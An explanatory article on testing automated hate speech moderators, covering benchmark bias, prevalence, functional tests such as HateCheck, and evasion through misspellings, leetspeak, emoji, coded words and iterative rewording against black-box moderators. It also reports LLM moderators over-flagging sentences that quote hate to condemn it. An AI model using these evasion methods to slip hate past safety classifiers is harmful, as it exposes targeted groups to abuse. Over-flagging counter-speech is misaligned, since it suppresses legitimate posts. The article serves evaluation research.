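# Testing hate speech moderation: fixed perturbations and posters who adapt

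## How posts are moderated automatically and how a moderator is scored

Automated hate speech moderation uses software to decide whether a post breaks a platform's rule against attacking people for their race, religion, disability or a similar trait. Here, "moderator" means the software, and "human moderator" means a person who does the same job. Developers usually score a moderator on a clean benchmark, which is a set of posts that people have labelled as hateful or not. A clean benchmark isn't designed to include evasion, which means deliberately changing the form of a post so that the moderator misses it but the intended readers still understand it. It also doesn't test whether the moderator catches a post that someone has reworded after it was removed.

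How to test for this is an open question even for people close to the platforms. Meta and other companies are moving toward using large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, to enforce their content rules, according to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has had early and confidential access to Meta's new system but still asks the public for advice on how to test and audit such systems.

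### From the post to a score

A hypothetical platform forbids calling any group of people "turnips", which stands in here for a slur. A user writes, "All cyclists are turnips."

The simplest check is a word filter, which blocks any post containing a string of letters on a forbidden list. A filter for "turnip" catches the sentence, but it also blocks harmless posts such as recipes for turnip soup. If the platform sets the filter to ignore spaces, it also catches "t u r n i p s", but then it blocks "How do I turn iPad alerts off?" because "turn iPad" contains the same six letters in a row. Operators can write exceptions for such accidents, but they can't list spellings that nobody has thought of yet.

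Platforms also compare new posts with posts they have already removed. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a system that acts on anything identical or very close to known violating content, which suits material that users copy millions of times. The same page notes that changing two words can turn a false headline into a true one, and that software handles such differences badly. Posters who try to evade moderation create the opposite problem by changing the wording while keeping the meaning.

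A trained classifier comes next. Developers take thousands of labelled posts and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make its outputs match the labels as often as possible. For a new post, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1. The score can be high even if the post contains no listed word, provided that it resembles hateful posts from the training data. One such service, Perspective API, will shut down after December 31, 2026, and nobody will then be able to check published tests against it.

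An LLM moderator works from a written policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained at Meta. Its input combines an instruction, the policy and the post, and can include the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. The model writes out its reasoning and then a label, and the developers read off the probability it assigned to "violation". OpenAI's moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard, also takes the operator's policy and the user's post in separate parts of its input, according to the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. Our imaginary platform could add a sentence to its policy saying that recipes are fine and that the insult counts however the poster spells it, but it would need a test to find out whether the model applies that sentence.

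Classifiers are still useful alongside LLM moderators. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning from a policy, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can need a lot of time and computing power. One answer is to use both kinds of model, as OpenAI does in its own AI products (not on a social network's posts). According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content in some subject areas, and a slower reasoning model reviews it.

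In a chain like this, a post that evades the initial classifier never reaches the LLM moderator, so testing the LLM alone can overstate how well the whole pipeline works. If every post goes through every stage, testing a single stage can instead understate the pipeline's performance.

### From the score to an action, and to an appeal

To act on a model's scores, a platform has to choose a threshold, the score at which it treats a post as a violation. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for developers, uses the example of two emails that a spam model scores at 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder, but with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. In moderation, raising the threshold means fewer posts are wrongly removed but more hate is missed. Using a score lets the platform choose this balance and change it later without retraining the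 model.

Adjusting the threshold gives less control over LLM moderators that reason step by step. Liu and colleagues observed that these models' scores bunch near 0 and 1, because the written reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model produces the label. If almost no posts score between 0.3 and 0.7, moving the threshold within that range changes almost no decisions. They tried two fixes. In one, they averaged the score over several separately generated chains of reasoning. In the other, the model gave a first label, answered some narrower questions and then gave its final label.

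Meta says a separate enforcement system acts on the prediction. It can delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human review. A platform might delete posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a person. If "All cyclists are turnips" scored 0.83, a person would review it.

Human moderators review what the software misses or cannot decide, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Meta moves the potentially most harmful content to the front of the queue, and its software answers some user reports without human review. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a split between easy and hard cases, in which the LLM supplies reasons to help a human expert decide the hard ones. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) sets out Meta's plan to move in phases to "AI-first enforcement" wherever the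 new systems have consistently beaten the existing ones in the company's tests. People will still make the most complex decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts, and users can still appeal when Meta acts on a post.

Appeals can correct the removal of a harmless post, because the person who posted it will complain, but they don't catch hateful posts that stay up. At best, a reader reports those, and an evasive post's intended readers are the least likely to do so.

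### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful. The table gives invented counts for one moderator at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Hateful and flagged (true positives) | Hateful and missed (false negatives) | Harmless but flagged (false positives) | Harmless and left alone (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 60 | 740 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 50 | 10 | 790 |

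Recall is the share of hateful posts that the moderator catches, which is 180 of 200, or 90%, at the lower threshold. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 180 of 240, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the moderator flags, here 60 of 800, or 7.5%. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate because both involve the same 60 posts, but the denominator is all flagged posts for precision and all harmless posts for the false-positive rate. Precision therefore depends on prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful, and falls as hateful posts become rarer.

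F1 combines recall and precision into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At the lower threshold, F1 is about 82%. At the higher one, recall drops to 75%, precision rises to 94%, and F1 is 83%. The F1 scores are nearly equal, but at the higher threshold the moderator misses 30 more hateful posts and wrongly flags 50 fewer harmless ones. Google points out that all these measures are calculated at a single fixed threshold and change when it moves, so a published F1 is hard to use without its threshold. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less useful when hate is rare, because a moderator that never flags anything is 99% accurate if 1% of posts are hateful.

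Platforms' own statistics can mislead in a similar way. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports a "proactive rate" above 97%, meaning that Meta's systems found that share of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Meta acknowledged that this rate excludes hate speech nobody found, so it differs from recall, although the two are easy to confuse.

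Tests of evasion also report the attack success rate, the share of attacked posts that the moderator misses. This rate means little without knowing which posts the tester started from and what condition, if any, the altered posts had to meet on readability and preserved meaning. Suppose a tester alters 200 hateful posts, of which the moderator originally caught 180. After the changes, it misses 90 of those 180 and still misses the other 20. The attack success rate is 50% if the tester counts only the 180 posts, and 55% if the tester counts all 200, which is equivalent to a recall of 45%. If readers can no longer understand 30 of the 90 newly missed posts, the evader gains nothing from those 30. Counting them as failed attacks lowers the first figure from 50% to 33%.

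### Why one changed letter can matter

Modern classifiers and LLMs process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into whole common words, fragments of rarer ones, and single characters where nothing longer fits. Each token has a number, and the model computes with lists of values it has learned for those numbers. A tokeniser might cut "turnips" into "turn" and "ips". With two letters swapped, "tunrips" might become "tun" and "rips". The exact cuts differ between tokenisers, but in this example the two spellings share no tokens.

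A person reading "All cyclists are tunrips" pauses for a moment at most, because the rest of the sentence and the rough shape of the word are enough to recognize "turnips". But the model receives different numbers, so what it learned about the original pair of tokens no longer applies directly. Replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet has a similar effect, because the computer stores the two letters under different codes even when they look identical on the screen.

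A model may still catch an altered post. Training text from the internet is full of misspellings, so the model may well have learned what a common one means, and it can also use the surrounding words. Developers can also clean up the text before it reaches the tokeniser.

### Altering a post once, or after every block

In a static test, the tester chooses every item before the moderator runs. The tester might swap the third and fourth letters of the insulting noun, which gives "All cyclists are tunrips", and every moderator in the comparison receives that same sentence. If a moderator flags it, the tester records a catch and moves to the next item.

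An adaptive evader is a poster, or a program standing in for one, who uses the moderator's earlier decisions to change the next attempt. If the moderator blocks "All cyclists are tunrips", the evader might try "t u r n i p s". A second block suggests that the problem is the word itself, not its spelling. The evader then writes "All cyclists belong in the soup with the other root vegetables", which stays up. A static test containing only the first two versions would have given this moderator a perfect score.

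The two results can differ widely. If a moderator catches 90% of altered posts, and each new attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, someone willing to try ten times would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are not independent. A poster who learns from each block should do better than that, while a moderator that detects the sentence's meaning may block it in every spelling. Attempts also take time and may get the account suspended, and the soup sentence is a weaker insult than the original. Researchers running an adaptive test therefore have to state how many attempts they allow and check that the final version still means what the first one did.

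Static tests still have one advantage over adaptive tests, where each moderator ends up facing different posts. In a static test, every moderator faces the same posts, so anyone can repeat the test and compare moderators directly.

How much an evader learns from a block depends on their access to the moderator. Black-box access means seeing only the moderator's outputs. White-box access means also seeing its internal parameters, from which a program can calculate which parts of a sentence most affect the score. A query is one submission of a text to the moderator to see its decision or score. Transfer means that an attack succeeds against a moderator it was not prepared against, for instance when the evader practised on a local imitation, called a surrogate. The amount of information available through black-box access varies. If a service returns 0.83 for one wording and 0.71 for the next,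 the evader can tell that the change helped, even if both posts would be blocked. If a platform simply removes both posts, the evader cannot tell whether the change helped. If it quietly demotes them, the poster may not realise that anything happened.

Researchers study evasion with several methods, which measure different things. Functional tests are groups of short constructed cases, each group checking one ability, such as recognising a misspelt hateful sentence. They can show that a moderator lacks an ability, but not how often posters exploit the gap. With fixed sets of altered posts, researchers apply perturbations, which are defined changes such as swapping two letters or substituting a synonym, and measure how much those particular changes reduce recall. Attack programs search for an alteration that a particular moderator misses. A successful attack shows that a miss can be found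 within the program's query budget, but not that a person would ever write it. In rewriting experiments, a person or a language model revises a post after each verdict, and researchers record how many rounds evasion takes and how the post's meaning changes. Collections from platforms contain wording that people really used, including algospeak, the vocabulary that users adopt to avoid real or imagined automated moderation, but they include only the evasion that the collectors recognised. Studies of communities before and after a ban or warning come closest to observing adaptation directly, but slang also changes for reasons unrelated to moderators.

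## Benchmark scores compared with scores on random samples of posts

A moderator can do well on a clean benchmark and badly on a platform even if nobody tries to evade it. Hateful posts are much rarer on a platform than in a benchmark, and the two often contain different kinds of hate. Researchers can measure both effects by labelling a random sample of posts, but this is expensive. About 0.29% of tweets in September 2022 were hateful, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). To measure a recall of around 60% to within five percentage points, a tester needs about 370 hateful posts, which at that prevalence means labelling about 127,000 random tweets.

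### How researchers find hateful posts to label

Most researchers instead search for hateful posts, usually by keyword. For a platform that forbids calling people "turnips", they would download posts containing "turnip" and ask people to label them. They would get many insults and some recipes, but they would miss "People who ride bikes shouldn't be allowed to live here", which attacks the same group without using the word. Others collect posts from communities where hate is common, such as Gab, a social network with little moderation.

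*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three abuse datasets and finds that offensive or abusive posts are far more common in all three than on social media generally. The excess was smaller where researchers had added likely abuse to a random sample, or had searched for words that aren't offensive in themselves. The choice of keywords can also skew a dataset against the people it is supposed to help protect, because some keywords may be common in those people's speech, as *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) warns. Some benchmarks also contain hate written by language models, and *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that detectors tend to score higher on it than on human-written hate.

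These choices affect more than the dataset they were made for. Vidgen and Derczynski examined 63 public datasets in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (2020) and observed that three of them dominate the field. A model trained on one dataset may also do badly on another because, according to the survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), some datasets consist mostly of explicit abuse while others contain mainly implicit kinds, such as stereotypes.

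*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, gives the clearest measurement of what keywords miss. The researchers drew up 89 hate-related keywords and 45 names for groups that are often attacked, and used them to collect tweets. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets collected this way contained none of the keywords, compared with 93.8% of those in a random sample (about 46 of 49). The people who wrote those 46 tweets weren't necessarily trying to avoid detection.

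### The same classifier at different prevalences

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. This formula gives its precision at any prevalence:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The table applies this formula to 100,000 posts. The 31% row uses NaijaHate's figure for the share of hateful posts in English hate speech datasets, and the 0.29% row uses the Twitter estimate above.

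| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful and flagged | Hateful and missed | Harmless but flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 31% | 24,800 | 6,200 | 3,450 | 88% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 0.29% | 232 | 58 | 4,986 | 4% | 0.08 |

The classifier is the same in every row, and nobody is evading it. It is 16 times as likely to flag a hateful post as a harmless one (0.80 divided by 0.05). It therefore flags 16 hateful posts for every harmless one when the two kinds are equally common, but 16 for every 99 harmless ones when only 1% of posts are hateful. To get back to 94% precision at 1% prevalence without losing recall, its developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.05%.

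Recall stays at 80% throughout the table because the threshold is fixed. In practice, few platforms would accept deleting 4,950 harmless posts to remove 800 hateful ones, so the operator would raise the threshold, and recall would fall too.

### HateDay

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested public detectors on a random sample of tweets from a single day. They started with all the tweets from the 24 hours beginning on September 21, 2022, about 375 million. After dropping retweets, they drew 240,000 tweets at random: 20,000 for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 for each of four countries whose users tweet mostly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

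Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was used. A hateful tweet had to promote violence against people, or attack, abuse or threaten them, because of a characteristic such as race or gender. Insults and swearing without such a target counted as offensive. Before starting, the annotators practised on batches of 100 posts until they reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three then agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. Most tweets are plainly harmless, so this figure is weak evidence that the annotators agreed on which tweets were hateful.

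On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, with the share ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were much more common than hateful ones, at 2.5 times the rate in French and 19 times the rate in Portuguese.

The detectors were Perspective API, up to five of the most downloaded open models for each language or country, and two small LLMs, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. The researchers asked each LLM three times whether a post was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as its score. This put the LLMs at a disadvantage because the method could produce only four scores and the prompt did not define hate speech.

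Tonneau and colleagues compared the detectors on average precision, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. They sorted the posts from the highest score to the lowest, calculated what share of the list was hateful up to and including each hateful post, and averaged those shares. If the only two hateful posts are first and fourth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 75%. Across all detectors, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of functional tests, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

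The size of the drop varied a lot. These are the results for Perspective API in five languages:

| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |

In French, Perspective API did almost as well on random tweets as on the academic datasets. At the other extreme, one open English model scored 98.7% on HateCheck and 4.2% on random tweets.

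Average precision also falls with prevalence. A detector that assigns scores at random gets an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, about 0.7% here, so 9.4% is far better than chance. Some of the open models had probably also seen part of the academic datasets in training, which would inflate the 40%. The drop from 40% to 9.4% therefore doesn't mean that the detectors became four times worse at recognising hate.

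Prevalence is only part of the explanation. HateDay's error analysis found that offensive tweets that weren't hateful made up about a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. Detectors also gave high scores to people quoting someone else's hate in order to object to it, and to harmless sentences that would have been hateful if a few letters were changed. Some high-scored replies may have been hateful, but the annotators couldn't tell without the conversation around them.

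Among the hateful tweets that detectors missed, attacks based on politics were over-represented in 10 of the 12 samples and attacks based on gender in 7. Political hate was also more common in most of the samples than in academic datasets. Detection was better where the groups covered by academic datasets more closely matched the groups that people attacked (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples). The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with performance.

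The political category is a problem for anyone applying these results to a particular platform. HateDay counts "Greens are vermin" as hateful. If a platform's rules don't protect political groups, a moderator would be right to leave that tweet up, but the test would count it as a miss. In German, political attacks made up 66% of the hate in the sample, so counting them as hate could matter a good deal.

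In the 2026 follow-up, Tonneau and colleagues labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day using Twitter's own hate speech policy. They still found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. Even GPT-5.1, a far more capable LLM than the two in HateDay, reached high recall only at very low precision. But platforms could use the scores to decide which tweets human moderators should look at first, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The platforms' own systems may also do better than any of these detectors, because they can use private data such as a user's history.

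### NaijaHate

The Nigerian study allows a closer comparison because Tonneau and colleagues trained most of the models themselves and knew how they had collected each test set. They trained these models on about 4,000 tweets, found partly by keyword and partly by using a model to pick out likely hate. They tested the models on three sets: tweets held back from the training collection; about 2,000 tweets that the models had scored highly, half of which were hateful; and 30,000 random tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful.

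The best models had an average precision of between 83% and 90% on the held-back and high-scored tweets, and about 34% on the random tweets. These scores are the basis for the finding that biased test sets overstate performance at least two-fold. The gap was larger when averaged across the models, with scores of 74% on the held-back tweets, 82% on the high-scored tweets and 21% on the random ones. Because the overstatement is in average precision, recall on the random tweets was not necessarily half its benchmark level.

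Perspective API scored 60.2% on the high-scored tweets and 4.3% on the random ones. Half of the high-scored tweets were hateful, so random guessing would have scored about 50% on them, compared with about 0.16% on the random tweets. Perspective API therefore did better relative to chance on the random tweets, even though its raw score was much lower.

Some errors were unrelated to prevalence. One model trained on American data gave very high hate scores to a common Hausa greeting because a word in the greeting is spelled like an American slur. More labelled data from the United States wouldn't fix this.

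Both datasets contain few hateful posts, which limits the precision of recall estimates. With NaijaHate's 49 hateful posts, a recall estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. HateDay's Kenyan sample has only 31. Still, the ranking of models in NaijaHate was fairly stable across the three test sets, which suggests that a biased benchmark can sometimes rank the better model higher even when its scores are far too high.

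### Changes in language over time

A benchmark's posts also become dated as language changes. The problem is most obvious with word lists. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) points out that lists compiled in advance miss new insults and can flag harmless uses of words whose meaning has shifted. Trained models have the same problem to some degree.

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on English Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022, taken from a Singaporean dataset. Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts. GPT-4o, the best of them, fell from an F1 of 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts but stayed at about 0.74 on harmless ones. The researchers suggest that models rely too heavily on older associations between words and hate.

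A falling share of hateful posts in the test set explains much of that decline, though. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts every year, which implies that it called practically everything harmless. Such a model's F1 on harmless posts is 2q / (1 + q), where q is their share of the test set. FLAN-T5-small's F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022, so the share of hateful posts must have fallen from about 50% to about 29%. At those shares, GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years but got somewhat worse on harmless posts, wrongly flagging about 31% of them in 2017 and 36% in 2022.

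The study's other experiment avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the same sentence. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a newly coined word or an existing word in a new sense, keeping the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the sentences. GPT-4o changed 9.4% and Perspective API 2.9%. Most new words aren't coined to evade moderation (the experiment used words like "doomscrolling"), so these results are evidence that unfamiliar wording alone can change a verdict.

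The researchers also checked whether the models that did best on four static benchmarks did best in these two experiments. The rank correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.19, and all the 90% confidence intervals included zero. These results give no sign that a good benchmark score predicts better performance on changing language, and with only 20 models, they are too little evidence to say that it predicts worse performance.

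### Which causes a random sample can measure

A moderator's score can be lower on a platform than on a benchmark because hate is rarer, the posts are different, and some people are deliberately evading it. A random sample can separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of different posts. The classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has an F1 of 0.86 on a benchmark where half the posts are hateful. At 1% prevalence, the same two rates give an F1 of 0.24. If its recall were 0.60 and its false-positive rate 0.06 on a random sample from the platform, also with 1% prevalence, its F1 would be about 0.16. Prevalence accounts for the fall from 0.86 to 0.24, and differences in the posts or in how people labelled them account for the fall from 0.24 to 0.16.

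Deliberate evasion is part of that second fall, but a random sample can't show how large a part. If someone writes "tunrips", the post doesn't show whether they were avoiding a filter or made a typo. A random sample also captures only how people wrote under the moderation at the time. Twitter's moderation in 2022 was weak, and about 80% of the hateful HateDay tweets in the 2026 follow-up were still online five months after they were posted. Most posters therefore had little reason to disguise anything, and deliberate evasion probably explains little of the gap that HateDay measured. Under a much stricter moderator, posters would have more reason to change their wording, and the old sample couldn't show how they would change it.

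The samples also lack posts that the platform removed before collection. This matters little for HateDay, whose tweets were collected ten minutes after posting. NaijaHate downloaded users' past tweets, so it lacks any that Twitter had already deleted.

### Hate that annotators don't recognise

Even a random sample can overstate recall, because it counts only the hate that annotators recognise. Suppose members of a forum start calling cyclists "kettles", and one posts "Too many kettles in town this week." Annotators who don't know the code will label the post neutral. If the moderator leaves it up, the test records a correct decision.

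Suppose a random sample contains 1,000 hateful posts, of which 200 use a code like this. The moderator catches 640 of the 800 plain posts and 20 of the 200 coded ones, so its true recall is 66%. If the annotators miss all the coded posts, they will count 800 hateful posts and measure a recall of 80%. They will also count as false positives the 20 coded posts that the moderator caught.

Coded words of this kind are hard to label because they keep their ordinary meanings. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled 19 words, including "snowflake", that have both a literal and a derogatory sense, and noted that posters can exploit the ambiguity to deny what they meant. An annotator with only a single post often can't tell which sense the poster intended.

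HateDay provides some indirect evidence that this biases recall upwards. Posts that only two of the three annotators considered hateful were significantly over-represented among those that detectors missed. Detectors thus seem to do worse on posts that people also find hard to judge, and they probably do worse still on hate that most annotators overlook. Majority voting adds to the problem, since one annotator who knows a code is outvoted by two who don't. The annotators' local knowledge was also limited in places. All three who labelled HateDay's Spanish tweets came from Mexico, although the sample included Spanish tweets from anywhere in the world.

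## Functional tests for spelling variation

Researchers can't be sure which misspellings in a random sample are deliberate, but they can in a functional test because they write the misspellings themselves. The best-known English collection of these tests, *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), divides hate speech detection into 29 abilities and has a separate test for each. The detectors in HateDay did far better on HateCheck than on random tweets.

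### How the researchers chose and wrote the tests

HateCheck draws on interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations whose work involves online hate, and on earlier research, including analyses of detectors' mistakes. These sources produced a list of 59 abilities to test in a detector. HateCheck covers the 29 that can be tested with a single English text and a clear label. It leaves out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

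Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones. The harmless sentences are contrasts, which resemble hateful sentences except for a few words that change the meaning. For our imaginary platform, "Calling cyclists turnips is cruel" would be a contrast to "Cyclists are turnips". A moderator that flags any sentence containing "turnips" would catch the hateful sentence but also wrongly flag the harmless one.

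The researchers generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. In the template "I hate [group]", for example, they filled the gap with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five trained annotators labelled each case, and they agreed almost perfectly (0.93 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). In 22 cases, fewer than four of the five chose the intended label. The researchers removed those cases and all others from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases, 2,563 of them hateful.

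### The five spelling tests

Five of the tests take hateful sentences and change their spelling in one way each:

- **Swapped letters** ("tunrips"). Simple misspellings can confuse detectors, and some users make them on purpose.
- **Missing letters** ("trnips"). One interviewee mentioned a slur written with one letter fewer than usual.
- **Missing word boundaries** ("Allcyclists are turnips"). Earlier researchers had fooled a detector this way, and the result resembles a hashtag.
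- **Added spaces** ("t u r n i p s"). This had also fooled a detector, and an interviewee had noticed people doing it.
- **Leetspeak** ("turn1ps"), which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols. An interviewee reported this too.

Röttger and colleagues tested four moderators. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model that developers adapt to a task by training it on labelled examples. One was trained on about 25,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues, and the other on about 100,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues. The other two moderators were commercial services, Perspective API and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the share of cases that each moderator caught in tests run around the end of 2020.

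| Test | Cases | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 133 | 69.9% | 58.6% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Missing letters | 140 | 59.3% | 47.9% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Missing word boundaries | 141 | 68.1% | 51.1% | 80.1% | 13.5% |
| Added spaces | 173 | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Leetspeak | 173 | 48.0% | 43.9% | 68.2% | 16.2% |

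These scores are too old to describe current moderators, but they help explain what a failed test means. Across the five tests, Perspective API caught about 76% of the 760 misspelt cases, compared with about 95% of the other hateful cases. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain some different sentences, but it suggests that misspelling caused some of the misses. SiftNinja caught about 13% of the misspelt cases and only 7% of the others. Its 11.3% on swapped letters is therefore poor evidence of a spelling problem, because it also missed nearly all the normally spelled hate.

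A missed case proves only that the moderator missed a sentence people could understand, at the threshold the researchers used (50% for Perspective API). At least four of five annotators judged each case in the final set correctly, so the misspellings had not made the sentences unreadable.

The number of cases also makes the percentages look more precise than they are. The total of 133 swapped-letter cases is consistent with 19 templates, each filled in with seven groups. Perspective API missed 15 of the cases, which could mean that it missed two templates for all seven groups and a third template for one group.

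The two BERT models provide the best argument for functional tests. On posts held back from their own training datasets, they had almost identical macro-F1 scores, 0.708 and 0.703. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts.) But on swapped letters, their accuracy differed by 11 percentage points. The Davidson version was also right on only 35% of the templated cases about women, compared with about 70% for each of the other groups. A developer looking only at the averages would have no reason to suspect either fault, but the functional tests reveal both. Because the two models share an architecture, the differences probably come from their training data. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding similar cases to that data, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

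### Arabic, Mandarin and emoji

Some of these misspellings don't carry over to other writing systems. Chinese, for instance, has no letters to swap and no spaces between words to remove. *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to ten languages, with 36,582 cases, and replaced the spelling tests that didn't fit.

The Arabic tests keep only the added spaces. New ones cover Latin characters in place of Arabic ones, repeated characters, accepted alternative spellings, and Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters and digits. Mandarin has three tests. One replaces a character with another that sounds the same, one splits a character into its component parts, and one uses pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters.

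The researchers tested XLM-T, a multilingual model that they had trained on only Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts to detect hate. In both Mandarin and Arabic, it scored lowest on text in Latin letters. In Mandarin, it caught 76.5% of the cases in pinyin, compared with 87.7% of those with split characters and 89.3% of those with same-sounding characters. In Arabic, its results ranged from 60.9% for Arabizi to 85.6% for accepted alternative spellings.

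Its Hindi results show a weakness in the spelling tests. XLM-T caught 89.7% of the Hindi cases with added spaces, but it also flagged about half of the neutral Hindi sentences that named a group. The spelling tests in both suites contain only hateful sentences, so a moderator that flags every sentence mentioning a group would do well on them, and one that flags everything would score 100%.

HatemojiCheck, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2022, partly solves this problem for emoji. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Pandey and Mukherjee, 2023) describes its seven tests. Four replace words with emoji: a verb, the name of a group, a description, or two of these at once. Two add an emoji to the sentence, a negative one after neutral text or a cheerful one after hateful text. The last replaces letters inside a word with emoji.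 The suite has 2,126 of these cases and 1,804 variants, in which Kirk and colleagues removed the emoji, reversed the meaning or changed the target to something unprotected, such as reptiles.

Das and colleagues ran the suite on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. These are its shares of correct verdicts on four of the tests:

| Change | Hateful, with emoji | Hateful, without emoji | Harmless, with the meaning reversed |
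|---|---|---|---|
| Verb replaced | 98.3% | 85.0% | 70.0% |
| Two words replaced | 74.0% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Cheerful emoji added | 63.9% | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| Letters in a slur replaced | 100% | 100% | 51.6% |

The cheerful emoji probably caused ChatGPT to miss hate, since it caught nearly all the emoji-free versions. Its perfect score on disguised slurs is less impressive because it also wrongly flagged nearly half of the harmless sentences in the last column, which follow the pattern "I hate people who say" followed by the slur. ChatGPT recognised the slur despite the emoji, but often failed to recognise that the sentence condemned its use.

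### Scores of LLM moderators since 2023

Das and colleagues also gave ChatGPT a definition of hate speech and asked it to say yes or no to whether each HateCheck case was hateful. It caught all the English cases with swapped letters, missing letters, added spaces or leetspeak, and 99.3% of those with missing word boundaries. It did much better than the moderators of 2020, though this may be partly because it was overcautious. It was right on only 41% of the English sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it.

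It scored lower on the spelling tests in other languages. For Arabizi, it caught 75.9% of cases and gave no label for another 20.3%, so it labelled only about 4% harmless. Das and colleagues' accuracy figures count an unlabelled case as an error, but a platform could send such a post to a human moderator.

Some later models did worse on misspelt English. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three open models on HateCheck in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, using several definitions of hate speech and averaging the results. On added spaces, Llama-3 was wrong 7.8% of the time, Flan-T5 24.8% and Mistral 33.0%. But Llama-3 also wrongly flagged 93.8% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it, compared with 76.6% for Mistral. A buyer who compared only the spelling scores would choose Llama-3 without noticing this.

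Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) wrote *SEAHateCheck*, a suite of functional tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and ran models on it and on an earlier suite for four languages used in Singapore. They left spelling tests out of the new suite to simplify translation, and only the Mandarin and Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) parts of the older suite have them. Among models without extra training, OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 between 0.80 and 0.89 across languages. Ng and colleagues write that recent LLMs have made detecting hate in such short texts "a trivial matter", which is hard to reconcile with those scores.

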